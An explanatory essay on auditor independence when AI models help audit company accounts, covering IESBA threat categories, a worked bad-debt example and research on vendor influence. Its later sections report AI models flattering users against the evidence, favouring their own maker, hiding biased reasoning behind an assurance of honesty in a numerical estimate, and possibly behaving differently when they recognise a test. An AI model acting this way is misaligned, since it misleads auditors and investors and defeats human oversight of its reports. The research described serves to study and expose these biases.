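# Can AI systems satisfy auditor independence when vendors and clients shape their behavior?

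## What is auditor independence, and where does AI enter an audit?

Auditor independence is the principle that whoever checks a company's accounts should be free of interests, relationships and pressures that could bias the result. Securities laws and professional codes require it of accounting firms and the people who work in them. Firms now use AI models for part of the checking. At least three parties can affect how such a model behaves: the company that sells it, the accounting firm that sets it up, and the company under audit, which supplies most of the documents the model processes.

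### The audit opinion and who pays for it

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm, which has the company as its client, examines them and signs an opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets what the opinion must contain. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a firm that finds no serious fault states that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the client's financial position and results. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. The firm offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, partly because its staff check only some of the evidence. It addresses the report to the shareholders and the board, signs in the firm's name, and must use the title "Report of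 Independent Registered Public Accounting Firm".

Investors and lenders rely on that signature because managers know far more about the business than they do. Economists call this imbalance information asymmetry, and an independent opinion helps reduce it, according to a notice on audit reporting in the Federal Register (2017). In 1984 the US Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog", as a PCAOB board member recalled in a speech to accounting academics, *In the Arena*. The speaker also listed lost independence among the causes of the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB as a regulator separate from the profession.

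Clients pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. In the current edition of its international code of ethics for the profession, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) treats a fee that the client negotiates and pays as a threat to independence in itself, but notes that users of accounts generally accept the practice. The code therefore limits the conflict without removing it. No audit fee may depend on the outcome of the audit. If a listed company or similar client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees two years running, the firm has to consider a review by an outside accountant before it issues the opinion. After five such years, it must normally give up the audit.

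### Two kinds of independence, five threats

IESBA divides independence into two parts. An auditor has independence of mind when they form a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. They have independence in appearance when no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt their integrity, objectivity or scepticism. The outsider need not be an accountant but must know enough to weigh the facts impartially.

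An auditor can be independent in mind without appearing independent, and vice versa. A partner who owns shares in a client may judge its accounts honestly and still fail on appearance. Another partner, with no visible tie to the client, may habitually defer to its finance director without any outsider noticing. Regulators can check shareholdings and family ties much more easily than they can establish what an auditor was thinking, so in practice they rely a good deal on rules about appearance.

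A threat, in the code, is a circumstance that could compromise independence. IESBA sorts threats into five categories.

| Threat | What might go wrong | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the auditor's judgment | The auditor owns shares in the client |
| Self-review | The auditor does not properly evaluate earlier work by the auditor or a colleague | The auditor installs a company's financial systems, then reports on how well they operate |
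| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers | The auditor argues the client's side in a lawsuit |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic or too accepting | The same person works on a client's audit for many years |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | The auditor learns that a promotion depends on accepting an improper accounting treatment |

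The firm decides promotions, so the pressure in the last row comes from the auditor's own employer. A single circumstance can also create several threats at once. For example, the firm stands to gain from the client's fee, and the client can withhold it.

If a threat is too great, the firm must remove its cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. A safeguard is an action that reduces the threat to an acceptable level, such as having someone outside the team review the file or having another firm repeat part of the audit. Most of IESBA's examples are about people, but IESBA now warns on its *Technology* page that AI can create new risks to independence or amplify old ones.

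### One estimate, followed through an audit

Much of an audit concerns facts that someone can check directly, such as whether a delivery took place. Pressure can influence estimates more easily. The PCAOB staff publication *Audit Focus* (2025) includes allowances for credit losses among the figures that rest on subjective assumptions and are open to management bias.

Customers owe a hypothetical wholesaler £40 million at the end of the year. Some of them will never pay, so the managers deduct an allowance for bad debts. They sort the debts by age and apply a loss rate to each group: 0.5% of the £30 million not yet due, 5% of the £7 million up to 90 days late, and 20% of the £3 million more than 90 days late. The allowance is £0.15 million + £0.35 million + £0.60 million, or £1.1 million. Every pound added to it reduces the year's profit, so managers who want to report a good year have a reason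 to keep the rates low.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the standard on auditing estimates, the auditor can test the managers' process, form an independent expectation, look at events after the year-end, or combine these approaches. Testing the process means checking that the list of debts is accurate and complete, then asking whether the loss rates fit past experience and current conditions. A model can do much of the reading of sales contracts, letters from late payers, and board minutes. Other software can flag odd entries, such as invoices re-dated to make old debts look recent. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes such mixed systems, in which a language model works alongside components that detect anomalies or estimate provisions.

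To form an expectation, the auditor can compare earlier allowances with what customers later paid, a technique the Journal of Accountancy described in 2009. Suppose the wholesaler's records show that 40% of debts more than 90 days late have gone unpaid in recent years. The allowance for the third group is then £1.2 million, which raises the expected total to £1.7 million, £0.6 million more than the managers deducted. A model could also produce this figure. PCAOB staff warn that auditors tend to anchor on management's estimate, meaning they start from it and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. It therefore matters whether the person or model forming the expectation has already seen management's estimate.

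The managers reply that a single customer owes half of the oldest debt, £1.5 million, and has just found new financing. If that customer pays in full, the auditor's own 40% rate applies only to the other £1.5 million, and the expected allowance falls back to the managers' figure of £1.1 million. The disagreement now depends entirely on how far to believe this explanation. The auditor can look for a payment after the year-end or read the financing agreement. An AI model can search the bank receipts, weigh the documents and draft a memo concluding that the allowance is reasonable or too low. The auditor must also consider whether the client's estimates, taken together, lean in one direction.

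By this point a model may have contributed to the reading, the flagging, the expectation and the conclusion, so an early error can affect later steps. If its summary of the board minutes omits a remark about the late-paying customer's troubles, the memo will rely on a record that makes the customer's position look better than it is. The FRC calls the general problem amplification risk, in which errors or biases that are trivial in one component grow as later components process them.

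The engagement partner, who leads the audit and answers for its opinion, still has to approve the result. The FRC states in a factsheet on its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* that the firm and the engagement partner keep full responsibility for audit quality. The PCAOB board member likewise said that AI may assist with procedures but cannot assume responsibility for the opinion. Accountability is therefore clear, but the AI may still have made the judgment in practice, since a busy partner may simply accept a fluent draft. IESBA's code calls this automation bias, the tendency to favour the output of an automated system even when other information gives reason to doubt it.

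### What firms use models for in 2026

The FRC's March 2026 factsheet lists current and potential uses of AI together. They include matching supporting documents to samples, checking the arithmetic in financial statements, summarising minutes, translating documents, sorting contracts and answering staff questions. More ambitious uses involve agentic tools, which pursue a goal through several steps with some autonomy and can carry out certain audit procedures. Some firms build their tools in-house and others buy them.

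PwC, one of the four largest accounting networks, has gone further in its public plans. Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year* reports that Shawn Panson, who leads the transformation of PwC's US audit practice, expected AI tools to cover every stage of an audit by 2026, from planning to the review of the financial statements. Panson also told CFO Brew, in *How AI is reshaping the audit*, that PwC builds and trains its own agents, controls the data that goes into them and measures their performance daily. Both accounts come from PwC itself, and covering a stage of the audit could mean anything from drafting a checklist to proposing the answer.

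There is less independent evidence. DataSnipper, an audit software vendor, reported an FRC official as saying that early use of generative AI was mostly for productivity tasks, not audit procedures, but that this is changing. DataSnipper also reported that inspections run about a year behind practice. The FRC planned to review the eight largest UK firms later in 2026.

Clients use models as well. O'Bannon (2026) reported in November, in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, that AI has moved into the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. PwC's *Oversight in the AI era*, a guide for audit committees, describes software agents that draft disclosures and support complex estimates. The wholesaler's £1.1 million, for example, might have come from a model. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo,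 2026), the October guidance from the American Institute of CPAs, the US professional body, covers both auditors' and companies' use of AI and advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its reporting.

### Who can shape the model

A large language model ("the model") is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main phases of training. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict missing or upcoming words in a vast collection of writing, and the model picks up grammar and factual knowledge as a result. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. Developers of chat models usually add preference training, which adjusts the model to produce answers that people or other models rate highly.

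The vendor is the company that develops or sells the model, or the audit software built around it. A vendor that develops the model chooses the training text, decides which answers count as good, and issues updates that may change the model's behaviour after an audit firm has begun to use it. A vendor can also be the firm's business partner or audit client.

The firm picks the model and may fine-tune it. It also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's question. Many firms will add retrieval, software that fetches passages from stored material, such as accounting standards or last year's audit papers, and gives them to the model with the question. These choices can decide what reaches the engagement partner. If the firm uses the system prompt to instruct the model to report only differences above £1 million, the model won't report the £0.6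 million gap in the wholesaler's allowance. Firms also have their own commercial interests in AI. In November 2026, the FRC warned them not to overhype their AI to sell clients additional services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

The client normally has no access to the AI system's settings. It influences the system through the contracts, ledgers, memos and explanations it supplies, and through what it leaves out. This influence can matter even when nobody intends harm. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads a memo from the previous year that contains outdated facts about the company. The memo changes what the system treats as important, and the final output omits considerations it should have included.

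The vendor, the audit firm and the client can all shape a model's behavior through feedback. Staff at the firm may rate or correct the model's answers, and the firm or the vendor may train later versions on those ratings. An auditor may also paste a client's objection into the conversation and ask the model to reconsider.

The firm can read its own system prompt and keep a record of every document it supplied. The vendor's part is harder to examine. The FRC notes that audit firms usually cannot obtain a vendor's training data, and so cannot evaluate it. In the FRC's view, a firm can still use the model, though the lack of access may affect how much testing it should do first.

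## Why do some people say an AI auditor has no conflict of interest?

Most of the human examples in IESBA's list of threats involve something that an auditor could gain, lose or wish to protect, such as shares, a promotion or a long acquaintance. An AI model has none of these things, which suggests a short argument:

1. A judge has a conflict of interest only if the judge has an interest of its own that pulls against an accurate judgment.
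2. An AI model has no salary, career, shares or friendships, so it has no such interest.
3. Therefore, an AI model that judges a client's accounts has no conflict of interest.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to reject a premise or show that it means less than it seems to.

### Who makes the argument

Few people say outright that an AI auditor has no conflict of interest. The accounting news site Going Concern came close in March 2017 with the headline "Robot Auditors Won't Have a Problem Giving Clients Bad News", for an item about a University of Missouri study. Software makers have a reason to advertise this, but Oversight's *5 Reasons Why Human Auditors Can’t Compete with Robo-Auditors* recommends the company's product on other grounds, including its ability to improve with every anomaly it detects.

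Libby and Witz (2024) studied a related belief among jurors in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, which reports two experiments about lawsuits against audit firms. They varied whether a person or an AI system had performed the audit procedures, and whether the firm had taken care to appear independent of its client. An apparent conflict had less effect on jurors' view of the firm's liability when AI had done the work, because jurors still saw the auditor as objective. Their summary for practitioners, *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, presents this as a possible answer to an old dilemma for firms, which want good relations with their clients but also want to look impartial.

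These experiments measured what jurors believed about AI, not whether the AI was objective, so they concern independence in appearance. If the jurors are wrong, a firm could use AI to reduce its legal risk from a conflict that still affects the audit.

The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes and rejects the argument that an AI auditor has no conflict of interest. It notes that AI systems are "meant to be immune" to lunches, career prospects and cash.

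### How strongly incentives affect human auditors

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the record of human auditors. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), collects examples of the pressure on them. The law professor Richard Kaplan, once a junior auditor at a large firm, recalled a culture in which "making trouble for a client was the road to professional oblivion". In 2014, PwC partners advised an auditor hoping for promotion that "you want these guys to like you", meaning clients.

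Enron is the best-known case. While auditing its 1997 results, the firm Arthur Andersen proposed corrections that would have cut the year's income from $105 million to $54 million. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. POGO quotes an estimate that Andersen earned $25 million a year from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services.

Such cases cannot show what the same auditors would have done under different incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers better evidence from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants obtain their yearly environmental audits. Normally a plant hires an auditor, who measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases and reports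 the results to the plant and the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | A sample near the end, with no effect on pay | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
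| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements at the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney gas, auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it). The repeat measurements put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

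The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the change. In response, the plants reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

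Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. The higher fee is a particular complication because the usual price was lower than the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably invented figures to save money as well as to please the plant. Pollution also has a true level that someone else can measure soon afterwards, whereas many accounting estimates remain open to argument for months.

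The results still support the intuition behind the no-interest argument, because auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But the reform changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, not the auditors themselves. If the plants had bought AI auditors under the usual system, each plant would have had a reason to buy the product most likely to pass it. Lenient products would have sold best, even though the products themselves had no stake in the sale. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in fields from finance to health care and likewise found that independence depends on how institutions are designed, including who selects and pays the auditor.

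### Bias that auditors do not notice

Conflicts of interest can also affect auditors who are trying to be honest. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that deliberate corruption is probably the exception and unconscious bias far more common. They called the gradual development of this bias "moral seduction". An auditor who wants to reach a certain conclusion focuses on the evidence for it and examines contrary evidence more critically, while sincerely believing the judgment is fair. The format of an audit adds to the problem because people endorse someone else's biased proposal more readily than they make one themselves, and auditors spend much of their time assessing figures the client has proposed.

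Small concessions can then accumulate. In the paper's illustration, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets that pass too, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear breach of the rules, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering up what they have done.

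In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) say their critic Nelson wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before any reform. They replied that doing nothing carried the greater risk.

In an experiment published later, three of the researchers gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US firms five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules offered no clear answer (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010, *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*). They told half of the auditors that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The first group's own valuations were also somewhat more favourable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

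No fee or promotion depended on these answers, so a role on paper was apparently enough to change them. The effect was modest. Because every participant had one role or the other, the investor's role may have made auditors stricter, rather than the company's role making them more lenient. The researchers also suspected that the role had an effect because the auditors knew it so well from their jobs. Habits they had acquired under real incentives may have persisted when those incentives were absent.

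In another experiment, people who were not auditors advised the buyer or the seller of a company, then gave a private estimate of its value. The researchers offered them a bonus if the private estimate came close to an impartial panel's. The estimates still leaned towards the side they had advised, which suggests that the participants believed their own biased figures.

This research gives the no-interest argument some support, because a machine without loyalties looks attractive if honest professionals cannot keep a client's wishes out of their judgment. But the auditors in the hypothetical cases had nothing to gain from their answers either, and their answers still varied with the employer they had in mind. Finding out whether AI models respond to an assigned role in the same way would require experiments on the models.

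### Having an interest and serving one

A measuring instrument can favour one party even if it gains nothing from the outcome. Suppose a merchant sells frozen cod under a contract that requires the fish to stay at −18°C or colder. The buyer relies on a thermometer in the lorry, but the merchant calibrates it to read two degrees too cold. Cod at −16.5°C then shows as −18.5°C and passes.

A judge has an interest if the result could make the judge better or worse off. A judge serves an interest if its judgments depend on what would benefit the judge or anyone else. An audit partner who owns shares in a client but values the client's debts fairly has an interest without serving it. The merchant's thermometer has nothing to gain or lose, but it serves the merchant's interest because its readings depend on what would benefit the merchant.

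The first premise counts only the judge's own interests, but other accounts of independence are broader. Moore and colleagues' 2006 paper requires that no goal "other than accuracy" affect an auditor's report, and does not limit this to the auditor's own goals. Raji and colleagues define independence as how far auditors can operate "without the influence of potentially conflicted stakeholders", so the conflict may lie with the people around the auditor. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes the ethics code of the American Institute of CPAs. The code tells members to be free of conflicts of interest and also not to "subordinate his or her judgment to others", which an auditor could do with nothing to gain.

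A defender of the argument can reply that the merchant has a conflict and uses the thermometer to act on it, but the thermometer itself has none. That is a reasonable way to use the word, and it makes the argument's conclusion true, but only about the instrument. It gives the buyer no reason to trust the reading. Similarly, an investor could accept that a model has no conflict of its own and still want to know who trained it, who wrote its instructions and who chose its documents. Strange Loop Canon describes an experiment in which some AI auditors dropped a valid objection after the AI system they were auditing explained itself. The post similarly concludes that independence is a property of "the system around the model".

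The second premise is true, since nobody pays a model or offers it a promotion, but a model can still have been trained towards something other than accuracy. For instance, preference training can favour an agreeable answer over a correct one, because people sometimes do. An audit firm does not need to decide whether a tendency to please counts as an interest, because the tendency could distort the wholesaler's bad-debt allowance either way.

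### Conflict, bias or plain error?

Others accept that a model's judgments can lean towards someone's interests but call this ordinary bias or error. On this view, all tools have faults, and firms should find and correct them without calling them conflicts of interest.

Some faults are only problems of accuracy, and the term "conflict of interest" would be useless if it covered every fault. If a thermometer drifts because its sensor is old, and nobody with a stake in the cod controls its upkeep, the buyer has only an accuracy problem. The same is true when a model misreads a faded invoice.

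The case is different when an interested party decides which errors to correct. Suppose the merchant owns 100 thermometers, of which 50 read two degrees too warm and 50 read two degrees too cold, so their average error is zero. The merchant repairs the warm ones because they make good cod fail, but never looks into the cold ones, which help cod pass. The thermometers now read one degree too cold on average, although nobody has falsified anything.

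The thermometers' errors were all innocent at first, but the merchant's interest explains which ones remain. An interest like this can show up in data, as it did in Gujarat. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell in a narrow range just below the legal limit, compared with 39% under the new one. Imprecise equipment alone would have scattered the readings on both sides of the limit.

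Whether firms and regulators call the problem a risk of error or a conflict of interest affects what they do. If they see only a risk of error, they test the tool and may have no reason to intervene until a test finds a fault. Even then, the merchant can repair the thermometer and go on calibrating it. Recognizing a conflict lets them act before anyone has proved a reading wrong, by requiring the merchant to disclose the arrangement, giving the calibration to someone else, or rejecting the thermometer. Independence rules already treat a partner's shares in a client this way.

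The word also affects what counts as proof. At hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, looked for an email or memo showing that consulting work had corrupted an audit. Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that unconscious bias may leave no such document, because the auditor never intends to do wrong. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement on the SEC's website, similarly criticizes defining the problem as intentional corruption, because that implies moral appeals or the threat of sanctions can solve it.

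Appeals and threats don't affect a thermometer, but they may affect the fish merchant who calibrates it. An AI auditor's vendor is among those in a similar position, though its stake in a client's accounts is less obvious than the merchant's stake in his fish.

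## How can a vendor's interests reach an audit judgment?

An AI vendor wants audit firms to buy its product, renew their contracts and think well of the company. Unlike the fish merchant, who wants a particular load of cod to pass, the vendor seldom cares about a particular set of accounts, and it will probably never hear of the wholesaler or its £1.1 million allowance. Its aims can still affect the allowance, because the vendor decides how to train the model, which settings to ship with it and when to replace it. Experiments support some of these routes, while others rest mostly on reasoning about incentives.

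### Training on the answers people prefer

In preference training, the developer first shows people two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It uses many such choices to build a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The developer then adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

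If the people who rate answers prefer agreeable ones, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or please users even when this makes its answers less accurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a small preference for such answers can grow. In the most common method, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The number β represents how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores.

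Suppose an auditor tells a model that the managers' £1.1 million looks right, although the evidence favours £1.7 million. Before preference training, the model agrees half the time and objects half the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. With β = 1, the model agrees 60% of the time, like the raters. With β = 3 it agrees 77% of the time, and with β = 5, 88%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, β = 3 would raise that to about 3%. Flattery should therefore grow most on questions where the model had no firm answer before training. In an audit, those are more likely to be estimates than arithmetic.

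To test whether real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, agreement with the mistake became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Preference training can thus make a model more honest or less honest, depending on the question. But when they compared two versions of one model, the version with full preference training agreed with users' mistakes more often overall.

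Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. If they are right, audit firms should be careful about training models on their own staff's ratings, since the auditor who hoped the allowance was fine would also grade the reply.

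Agreeing with users also seems to help vendors keep customers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

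The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. In both experiments, participants the AI agreed with rated its responses 9% higher for quality, were 13% more inclined to use the model again, and trusted it 6% to 9% more. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other participants did.

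These figures may overstate the commercial reward for flattery. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, and users might have responded better to a model that politely raised one good objection. An auditor also has less pride at stake in a client's allowance than in a family quarrel, and the person who enjoys an agreeable answer may not be the one who chooses the firm's software. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it increases use. That argument is more convincing for consumer chatbots than for audit tools, but audit tools often run on the same general-purpose models, so they can inherit sycophancy from models built for a market in which auditors are a small minority.

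A model with this habit tends to please whoever is typing, which in an audit is normally the auditor. If the auditor sounds suspicious, the model may exaggerate the shortfall. If the auditor repeats the managers' explanation approvingly, the model may accept it too easily. In the second case, the vendor's wish for satisfied users can benefit the client, even though the vendor has no opinion about the client.

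### Settings that suit the buyer

Vendors of audit software also choose how suspicious an entry must look before the software raises an alert. Suppose a tool scores 10,000 invoices, of which 20 have false dates. At a low threshold it flags 400 invoices, including 18 of the 20, while at a high threshold it flags 60, including 11. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the firm spends 100 hours on alerts at the low threshold and 15 at the high one. A vendor that advertises time savings has a reason to make the high threshold the default, and many firms may never change it. The vendor can also truthfully say that this setting reduces false alarms.

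This route is plausible, but the closest evidence comes from outside auditing and doesn't show anyone's motives. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on short descriptions of clinical research methods. Ten descriptions each contained one serious flaw, and ten were corrected versions of the same text. The models almost never approved a flawed description (3 of 2,100 responses). They differed far more on the corrected ones, where Anthropic's models recommended major revision 14.5% of the time and OpenAI's 48.8%. Both vendors' consumer products raised more false alarms than the APIs businesses use to build models into their own software.

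The product a firm buys can therefore affect how strictly the same text is judged, and test results for one product may not apply to another from the same vendor. The errors here tended towards too much criticism, the opposite of what the sales argument predicts. Excessive criticism could still lead to leniency later, because firms that waste hours on false alarms are likely to ask the vendor for fewer.

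### Do models favour their own maker?

A vendor has a more direct interest when a question concerns the vendor itself. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them. They used 25 kinds of prompt, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models graded how favourable each response was to the company. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their maker, after adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how damaging each story was. On their scale, 0 means equal treatment, and 1 would mean that a model always defends its maker and always condemns the other companies.

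| Maker | Partiality towards the maker | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from four companies favoured their maker, and models from the other three showed no clear bias either way. At each of the four companies, the newest model showed the least bias. Newer models may really be less biased, or they may be better at recognising a test and changing their behaviour in response.

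The experiment can't establish why the bias exists. A company might train for it deliberately or produce it by accident, for example by training on text from its own employees, who tend to speak well of their employer. Finke and Casper add a third possibility, that the bias develops without any training aimed at it. They point to a tension in the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude not to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users, but also to be quite cautious about causing the company reputational harm. An audit firm would want to know the cause of the bias before trusting a vendor's promise to fix it.

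*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions whose answers should not depend on which company the user mentions. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers slightly less favorable to Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of vendors.

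Another test shows that such a bias can operate without false statements. A user had an offer of a better-paid but duller job and asked only for relevant research papers, with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason not to worry about dullness. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of responses when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Any one of these reading lists could look reasonable. An AI system could bias an audit memo in the same way by choosing which contracts, letters or past cases to quote, and a reviewer who saw only that memo would be unlikely to notice.

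The name attached to a piece of work can also influence how a model grades it. Betley and colleagues asked AI agents to choose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models at random, so an impartial grader would have chosen each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose answers labelled with the name of an older Claude model 37% of the time and those labelled with OpenAI's GPT-4o 26%. OpenAI's agent favoured GPT-4o's name on general questions but not on proofs. The agents never told the user that the names had influenced their choices. The bias disappeared when the researchers instructed the agents to load only the questions and answers.

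Most audits, like that of the wholesaler with late-paying customers, have nothing to do with AI companies, so a model has no occasion to favour its vendor. The bias could matter if the client competes with the vendor, owns its shares or depends on demand for AI, and most obviously if the client is the vendor. For instance, a company that owns data centres may value them using forecasts of AI spending, and the auditor may ask a model whether those forecasts are too optimistic. None of these experiments used company accounts, so it is unknown whether the bias would carry over to such a valuation.

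Betley and colleagues also found that a model's written reasoning can hide bias in a numerical estimate. They asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. In one case, the donation required an answer below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that its estimate was honest. Although the preference was moral rather than commercial, an auditor reading that record would have found a series of defensible assumptions and an assurance of honesty, much as in a biased memo on bad debts.

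### A new version in the middle of an audit

Vendors often replace their models to cut costs, add abilities or please users. Suppose the firm tests a model in October and uses it in January to assess half of the wholesaler's overdue customers. The vendor then updates the model before the firm assesses the other half in February. Two customers with the same payment record may now receive different assessments. The October test no longer applies to the model in use, and a reviewer who repeats the January work may get a different answer.

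Versions of a model can differ widely in how readily they accept a false claim. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 fields, once neutrally and once with a confident but false claim from a supposed expert. OpenAI's GPT-4 adopted the false answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. Its successor, GPT-4.1, adopted the false answer 10% of the time. Customers choose between these two models by name, so a firm should not expect a gap this large from a routine update.

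A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. Cheng and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that drew a public backlash because users found it "overly sycophantic". Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a change for the worse on giving too much weight to short-term user preferences. The footnote by Cheng and colleagues also identifies the exact dated version they used. If an audit firm can fix the version in this way, it avoids changes mid-audit for as long as the vendor keeps that version available.

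### Why a vendor might want a strict model

The backlash over GPT-4o suggests that a vendor loses some goodwill once people notice that its model flatters them. Audit firms have stronger reasons than most customers to object, since a missed misstatement can bring a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty. Some will pay for a tool that flags weaknesses in their judgments. The incentives are also better than in Gujarat, where each polluting plant hired its own auditor, because the audit firm, not the client, chooses the model. But the client still pays the firm, so a firm that fears losing a client may not look for the most demanding tool, and a vendor that wants the firm's business has no reason to insist on one.

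Vendors have also made progress against sycophancy. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three older models on mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers sycophantically in 58% of cases. Most of those changes led to the right answer, but in 15% of all cases the models switched to a wrong one. In the tests by Çelebi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the expert's false answer 11% of the time and GPT-5 only 4%. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate with the false claim than without it. But on a sample of 100 harder questions without fixed options, GPT-5 followed the false claim 14% of the time and GPT-4.1 27%. Estimates such as the wholesaler's allowance are more like these open questions. In Furtmann and Gerard's 2026 study, a user's claim to expertise did not measurably change the models' verdicts.

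### Does better training carry over to new situations?

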